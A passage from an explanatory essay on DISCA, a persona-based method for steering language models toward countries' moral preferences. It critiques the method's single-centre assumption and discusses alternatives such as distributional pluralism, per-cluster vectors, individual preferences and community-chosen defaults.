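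The method makes little use of the country's identity. Giving each country the profile of the most distant one raised the distance from 0.356 to only 0.359 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.395 to 0.416 in the 14-billion-parameter version. In both models, the adjusted preferences were no closer to those of the right country's people than to those of people in randomly reassigned countries. Dao-Sy and colleagues report these checks and claim only that the method makes modest use of the country's identity.

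The theory behind DISCA also assumes a single centre. It models persona $i$'s preference as

$$\delta_i=\delta_h+\eta_i,$$

where $\delta_h$ is the country's true preference and $\eta_i$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$. If $\Delta_h$ is the correction the model really needs and $N$ the number of personas, the best fraction of the average correction to apply is

$$\gamma^*=\frac{\Delta_h^2}{\Delta_h^2+\tau^2/N}.$$

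With four personas and $\Delta_h = 1$, this is 0.8 when $\tau^2 = 1$ and 0.5 when $\tau^2 = 4$. More caution when the personas disagree more makes sense if they are unreliable guides to one answer. But people who answer 1 and 9 are not making errors around a true value of 5. Sorensen and colleagues made the same objection to ordinary training, which they said treats disagreement between people as noise.

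The four personas would not reveal such a split anyway, because each is an average. If half of every age group answered 1 and the other half answered 9, all four personas would answer 5 and the panel would look unanimous. For the United States, the four descriptions are identical on eight of ten values and differ only in national pride and views on contested moral issues. Personas defined by religion or politics would probably disagree more.

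### Other ways to set the target

One alternative is distributional pluralism. In the divided country, half of the model's answers would be 1 and half would be 9, so every answer would match some real people's views. This suits a simulated opinion poll or an overview of a debate. It is less useful to one person asking for advice, who would get one of the two answers at random.

Several vectors per group would let a user choose among them. Researchers could cluster survey respondents by their answers and build a vector for each cluster, so that people who answered 1 and people who answered 9 have separate vectors. Each vector would then be based on less data, and "conservative Danes" can become as much of a caricature as "Danes". But the clusters would at least be based on how people answered rather than on which country they live in.

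The most direct alternative is to ask individuals what they value, then put their answers in a prompt or use their feedback to build a personal vector like those of Luo and colleagues. Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend using a person's stated preferences where they are available, and say a system must never infer someone's values from nationality. But asking takes effort, and many people will not have a considered view on every question, so a system will still need some default.

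Communities could have a say over that default. Dao-Sy and colleagues stress that matching what most people in a country said does not show that the majority's preference should govern a decision. So far, members of a culture have mostly answered surveys, checked texts or rated outputs after researchers chose the target. They could instead choose which issues matter, write contrast pairs that include their own reasons, and reject labels that misdescribe them. Developers would still have to decide who speaks for a community. If a council of elders and a youth group want opposite targets, publishing both, each under the name of the group that chose it, would be better than averaging them.
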